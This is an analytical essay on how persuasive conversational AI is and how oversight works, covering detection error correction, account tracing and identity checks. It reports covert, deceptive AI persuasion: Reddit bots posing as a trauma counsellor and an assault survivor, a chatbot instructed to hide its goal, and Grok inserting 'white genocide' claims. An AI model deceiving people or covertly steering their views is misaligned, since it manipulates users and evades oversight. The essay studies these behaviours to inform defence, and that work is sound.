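For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) recruited 76,977 UK adults to talk with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement before and after the conversation. When the researchers instructed the models to rely on facts and evidence, agreement was 10.6 points higher on a 100-point scale than in a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Talking with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written, which implies an effect of about 7 points for the message alone. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of a GPT-4o conversation remained.

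Training affected a model's persuasiveness more than size did. Extra training aimed at persuasion raised the effect of a small open-weight model from about 6 points to 9, at least matching a version of GPT-4o from August 2024. Someone can run a model that small on their own computer, where no company would see how they use it. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

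*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), by a partly overlapping team, compared AI with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who were paid to prepare. AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did. The debaters then received coaching, and AI's advantage over them disappeared when the researchers limited it to replies of human length at human speed. Most of the advantage therefore seems to come from how many claims a model can fit into a conversation. Among people who answered again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to a statistically undetectable 0.4.

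Much less of this evidence comes from outside English-speaking countries. *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, by Vargiu and Nai, describes how Lin and colleagues tested chatbots that supported a candidate in the 2024 US presidential election, then repeated the experiment in Canada and Poland in 2025. According to Smithsonian Magazine, Trump supporters moved almost four points towards Harris and Harris supporters more than two towards Trump, while the average shift in Canada and Poland was about ten points. The candidates and elections differed, so the larger shifts don't show that persuasion works better in one language than another. Participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia. Polish has plenty of digital text, so its result may not hold for languages with less, such as Swahili or Kazakh.

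### Did Reddit users notice?

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran AI-powered accounts on the Reddit forum r/changemyview to test persuasion on people who had not agreed to take part. Users of the forum post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to any comment that changes their view. The accounts' personas included a sexual assault survivor and a trauma counsellor, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*.

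The team's extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), reports that 17% of ordinary AI comments earned a delta, compared with 3% of human comments. The rate was 18% when the model also received personal details inferred from the poster's history, and 9% when a model imitated the forum's style.

That comparison probably exaggerates AI's advantage. The human figure includes every direct reply, however careless, while the software chose the best of 16 drafts for each AI comment. The analysis also covers only 478 of the 1,061 posts, because the team excluded posts that were later deleted. Still, the personalised comments did better than 99% of users who commented regularly, so careless human replies can't explain the whole difference. *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers* reports that the university told 404 Media it would not publish the results, which leaves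 the abstract as the main record.

According to the abstract, users never raised concerns during the experiment that AI might have written the comments. Ho (2025) reports in *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* that the moderators learned of the experiment when the researchers told them. This is good evidence that nobody exposed the accounts, but weaker evidence that nobody suspected them, since a suspicious reader may say nothing. A researcher had also read every comment before it was posted.

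Reddit's automated spam filters did better than its users. They eventually shadowbanned 21 of the 34 accounts, hiding their posts without telling the owners, according to 404 Media's article as reposted by Administrata. The filters may have reacted more to how the accounts behaved than to the text of their posts.

### Persuasion in everyday chatbot use

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a working chatbot and had 3,160 Americans use it for their own purposes, whereas in most experiments the researchers arrange the persuasive conversation. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each user's position on universal basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally. Another group used an unmodified chatbot and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation opposing their view.

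Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single open conversation moved them by 0.36. In a ballot on a monthly payment of $1,500, these shifts would have been about 1 and 21 percentage points. The covert persuasion had less effect partly because many participants never had a conversation that mentioned basic income. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had had one. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the home page, the share reached only 60%. If the other 40% were unaffected, the average effect on the 60% was about 0.057 standard deviations, roughly a sixth of the effect of the open conversation.

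Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger that chatbots pose to democracies. Their conclusion is convincing for assistants whose users choose the subject, but it applies less to a forum such as r/changemyview, where people have already asked for political arguments and a bot only has to reply.

### Does identifying AI text protect readers?

Supporters of labelling can argue as follows:

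1. Software or trained people can identify AI text.
2. Platforms and publishers can then tell readers.
3. Readers who know that AI wrote a text are harder to persuade.

The claim that machine-generated text can be identified is weakest for short posts and for many languages other than English. Readers can be told that a text is machine-generated if the platform cooperates, but labelling laws cover only some text. The claim about how labels affect persuasion is the easiest to test, because an experimenter can label every text correctly.

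Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, gave 1,601 Americans a message by GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author. The messages raised support by an average of 9.7 points out of 100. The AI label changed this increase by 0.1 points compared with no label (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 2.0) and by −1.0 points compared with the human label (−2.9 to 0.8).

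Participants generally believed the label, since 94.6% of those who saw it thought AI was the author, compared with 31% of those who saw no label. The experiment can't exclude a small effect on persuasion, because the interval includes a reduction of nearly a fifth. Older people responded about 3 points less to a message labelled as AI than to one labelled as human. The word "expert" may also have made the AI label more reassuring than the plain "AI" label that a law would require.

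Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested labels in live conversations with 1,500 UK adults. A persuasive chatbot moved attitudes by 12.6 points without a label and 13.1 with a prominent AI label. The label could hardly have helped, because 98% to 99% of participants in every group knew they had talked to an AI. A third group saw the same label and the chatbot's actual instructions, including the position it would argue for and an order to hide its goal. Their attitudes moved by only 6.3 points.

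People evidently resist persuasion more when they learn a chatbot's purpose than when they learn only that it is a chatbot. But disclosing the purpose depends on an honest operator. A campaign that openly runs a chatbot could be required to publish the chatbot's instructions, as Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest, but a covert campaign would publish false instructions or none.

Some older results suggest that labels do make AI-written arguments less persuasive. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments labelled as AI-written to be significantly less persuasive than identical arguments labelled as human. However, people's judgments of how persuasive an argument is poorly predict whether it changes their opinion. Similarly, in *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026), participants believed that a model was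 either American or Chinese. They reported less human-like trust in the foreign model, but it persuaded them just as much. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), warnings that a chatbot tended to flatter its users slightly lowered trust in it but had limited effect on whether people took its advice.

*Unspectacular Feed* (2026) cites research in which labels about how a post was made reduced belief in misleading posts, although labels that said only that a post was AI-generated had little effect on people's intention to engage with it. It also cites 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people trusted someone less after that person disclosed using AI. A general duty to label would therefore reduce trust in honest writers while doing little to weaken a persuasive message.

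The case for identifying AI text to protect individual readers is therefore weak. Identification can still help investigators count machine-generated texts and trace their source, because neither task depends on how readers react to a label.

### Estimating how much text is machine-generated

An investigator can estimate the share of machine-generated text in a large collection without a reliable verdict on any single text. Let *p* be the true share. A detector flags some of the machine texts correctly and some of the human texts by mistake, so

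flagged share = *p* × TPR + (1 − *p*) × FPR.

Solving for *p* gives

*p* = (flagged share − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

Suppose a detector flags 6% of the posts on some topic. The table shows how the estimate depends on the detector's TPR and FPR.

| TPR | FPR | Estimated share of machine text |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 5.6% |
| 90% | 3% | 3.4% |
| 90% | 5% | 1.2% |
| 50% | 1% | 10.2% |
| 50% | 5% | 2.2% |

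If an investigator assumes a false positive rate of 1% and it is really 5% in the language concerned, they will estimate that 5.6% of posts are machine-generated when the true share is 1.2%. Collecting more posts doesn't correct this error, because the assumed rate is still wrong. Two countries with equal amounts of machine-generated text can seem to have very different amounts if the detector makes more mistakes in one country's language.

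Investigators can address this by measuring both the false positive rate and the true positive rate on local text. With about 1,000 posts known to be human, they can measure a false positive rate near 1% to within about 0.6 percentage points. Many low-resource languages have that many posts from before ChatGPT, although investigators would have to exclude machine translations. The true positive rate is harder to establish because nobody knows which models people are using or what prompts they give them.

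No correction works if a detector flags machine-generated texts hardly more often than human ones. If it flags 3% of machine-generated texts and 1% of human texts, a rise of 0.2 percentage points in the flagged share would raise the estimated share of machine-generated texts by 10 points. A similar problem occurs on Reddit. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) tested Fast-DetectGPT on the output of four language models and found that it could not detect comments generated by most modern models.

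### A misleading comparison between countries

Wu, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity*, ran the detector EditLens on 995,629 LinkedIn posts of at least 50 words from 2025 and 2026. It put 23.2% of them in its highest category, "AI-generated", but also wrongly put 6.6% of posts from 2012 to 2022 there. Correcting for the detector's errors gives a true share of about 20% if it detects 90% of AI-generated posts, and about 31% if it detects 60%. Both figures assume that the false positive rate hasn't changed, which is uncertain because the old and new posts came from different data companies.

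The study also reports higher average EditLens scores for authors in Brazil, Pakistan and India than for authors in the US and the UK. The scores run from 0 (human) to 1 (AI-generated). The table also gives the study's figures for English posts alone.

| Country | Average score, all posts | Share of posts in English | Average score, English posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 0.589 | 6% | 0.483 |
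| Italy | 0.548 | 40% | 0.501 |
| Germany | 0.528 | 64% | 0.506 |
| Nigeria | 0.521 | 99.8% | 0.521 |
| India | 0.513 | 99.6% | 0.513 |
| United States | 0.492 | 99.3% | 0.492 |
| United Kingdom | 0.480 | 99.6% | 0.480 |

Brazil has the highest score of the 20 countries in the study, but on English posts alone it scores slightly below the US. EditLens may give higher scores to Portuguese, whoever wrote it. Brazilians may also use AI more when they write in Portuguese, and the 118 Brazilian authors who posted in English may differ from the other 824. Scoring Portuguese posts from before ChatGPT would help decide between these explanations.

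Language can't explain the higher scores in Nigeria and India, where nearly all the posts are in English. People there may use AI more, or EditLens may give higher scores to human writing in Nigerian and Indian English. The study reports only an overall false positive rate for the older posts, so its figures fit both explanations. The gap between India and the US is also only 0.021, compared with 0.114 between old and new posts. A ministry that used this ranking to decide which country's posts to investigate could be reacting to the detector's errors.

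### Published estimates and how researchers checked them

The best-checked estimates come from Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*. They compared word patterns in a whole collection with those in known human and machine text, and found the mixture of the two that fit best, without classifying individual documents. They estimated that a language model had written or substantially modified about 18% of the text in US consumer complaints by August 2024, 24% in press releases on one distribution service and 14% in United Nations press releases.

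To check the method, the researchers mixed human-written documents from before ChatGPT with machine-generated ones in known proportions, from 0% to 25%. The estimates were always too high, by up to 3.3 percentage points. For UN press releases, a true share of 10% produced an estimate of 13.1%. If the same error applies to the real releases, the published estimate of 13.7% corresponds to a true share of about 10.6%.

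The researchers nevertheless describe their results as a lower bound, because the method misses machine text that people have edited heavily and text from models that imitate human writing well. Both errors can occur at once, and the checks measured only one of them. Most of the text was in English. The estimated share of machine-generated text was about 20% for UN teams in Latin America and the Caribbean, compared with 11% to 14% for other regions. Checking the method separately in each region would show whether that difference is real.

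In *Machines in the Crowd?* (2025), La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli ran Fast-DetectGPT on Reddit comments of at least 250 tokens in 51 communities from 2022 to 2024, using a very strict threshold. The highest monthly share of comments flagged as machine-generated was 8.5%, in r/teenagers in February 2023, while r/politics never exceeded 1.3%. The study doesn't correct for machine text that the threshold misses, and only 9 million of 38 million comments were long enough to include, so these figures can't show that political discussion on Reddit is mostly free of machine text.

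None of these studies measures persuasion. They count a press release, a complaint and a covert political post alike as machine text. Even a small share of machine text can matter if a few accounts reach many people.

### Tracing accounts and coordination

Investigators can look for connections between accounts to find out who is behind a campaign. Accounts that one operator controls may post at the same times, share the same links or repeat each other's wording. These signs don't depend on whether a person or a model wrote the posts, and timing and shared links are just as visible in Bengali as in English. The signs are harder to interpret, because genuine activists also coordinate and reuse slogans. A platform therefore needs people who know the local language and politics to review accounts before it removes any.

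Companies that run language models can observe a persuasion campaign earlier, when the text is being generated. OpenAI looks at patterns of behaviour instead of isolated exchanges with a model, according to its report *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). In one case from 2026, it matched a batch of comments from a single ChatGPT account to posts by six accounts on X (Help Net Security, *Fraudsters integrate ChatGPT into global scam campaigns*), a link that no detector could have established from the posts alone.

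OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes several covert influence operations. In one, a user associated with Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026), but the user also had it edit status reports, which revealed a much wider effort to suppress dissent. These reports showed more about the campaign's purpose and scale than its posts could have.

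Three later OpenAI reports contain similar evidence. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of accounts, probably Chinese, that the company banned in June. *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes operators who invented American and Chinese immigrant personas and asked ChatGPT to edit their work reports. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), published in August, describes banned Russian accounts that had promoted a supposed community of experts based in Israel.

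Even this evidence can be inconclusive. In another case, OpenAI found that an X account had posted images also used in an earlier Chinese operation, but did not think the overlap was enough to establish a connection. The reports also cover only cases that one company found and chose to publish, so they can't show how many operations it missed. An operator who runs an open-weight model privately leaves no records with any provider. A year with few published cases could mean fewer campaigns, better concealment or less investigation.

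### Platform data and tests before release

Independent researchers could check what the companies say if they had the data. The EU's Digital Services Act entitles vetted researchers to request data from the largest platforms, but the studies of LinkedIn and Reddit relied on other sources. Wu and colleagues used posts from commercial data providers, with no share counts and no follower numbers for most posts. La Cava and colleagues used public archives of Reddit. Neither source includes login records, which would help show whether one operator controls several accounts.

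Reactions are also easier to measure from public data than changes of mind. Wu and colleagues found that when an author's post scored 0.1 higher for AI, it received 1.5% more reactions and comments, mostly because such posts were longer and contained fewer links. These counts don't show whether a post persuaded anyone, because people who reject its claims can also comment on it.

Private chats are even harder to study. In May 2025 the chatbot Grok inserted claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects. This was hard to miss, but users might not notice a chatbot that favoured one side more subtly. Identifying its text as AI-generated would not help, because users already know they are talking to a chatbot. Velez and colleagues show one way to study such influence, by giving consenting participants a chatbot and recording what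 happens. An auditor with access to a company's instructions to its chatbot could also look for deliberate steering, though steering introduced in training might not appear there.

Testing a model for persuasiveness before release would give regulators an earlier warning. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) offers a possible design. It randomly assigned people to a chatbot from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI, to a video of a human advocate, or to unrelated material, and then measured their policy attitudes. Those models were already public, but a company could run the same test before release. The test would have to include instructions and training aimed at persuasion, because the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues found that both can make a model considerably more persuasive. It would still measure only what happens once a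 persuasive conversation begins, and Velez and colleagues found that such conversations often don't begin in ordinary use.

| Means of oversight | What it can show | In low-resource languages | In private chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence estimates | Share of machine text in a collection | Reliable only after local measurement of both error rates | Nothing, unless users share their messages |
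| Tracing accounts | Links between accounts | Timing and links still work, but local knowledge is needed to interpret them | Little, except for the platform that carries the chats |
| Providers' threat reports | Requests, plans and drafts | Any language the model handles, if investigators look | Only chats with that company's models |
| Researchers' data access | Spread of posts and reactions | Public posts, if platforms provide them | Only chats of people who consent |
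| Tests before release | How persuasive a model can be | Only languages in which someone runs the test | An imitation of a chat, not real use |

### Identity checks and anonymous speakers

Requiring people to prove their identity before posting would make networks of invented people more expensive to run. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) mention account verification as one barrier that may keep persuasive AI from reaching its targets. The Zurich researchers could not easily have created 34 accounts if each had needed a different person's documents.

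Much of the harm from requiring users to identify themselves would fall on the people who most need anonymity. A real survivor of sexual assault may be willing to write about it only on a forum that doesn't ask for a name. Dissidents have reason to fear that a government will obtain a platform's identity records, and the Chinese operation in OpenAI's February report aimed to silence people like them. Other people have no accepted identity documents. The forum in the Zurich experiment has about 3.8 million users. If 1% of them could not or would not identify themselves, a strict rule would exclude about 38,000 people to stop a few dozen false accounts.

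An identity check would also not stop much covert persuasion. It ties an account to a person but doesn't show who wrote a post, and a verified user can still paste in a model's text or rent out an account. For a public forum, it makes more sense to limit how quickly new accounts can post, ask for proof only when an account's behaviour raises suspicion, and let users appeal without giving a public name. Reddit's filters stopped 21 of the 34 Zurich accounts without the use of identity documents. The other 13 got through, so a platform that protects anonymity in this way will miss some covert accounts.
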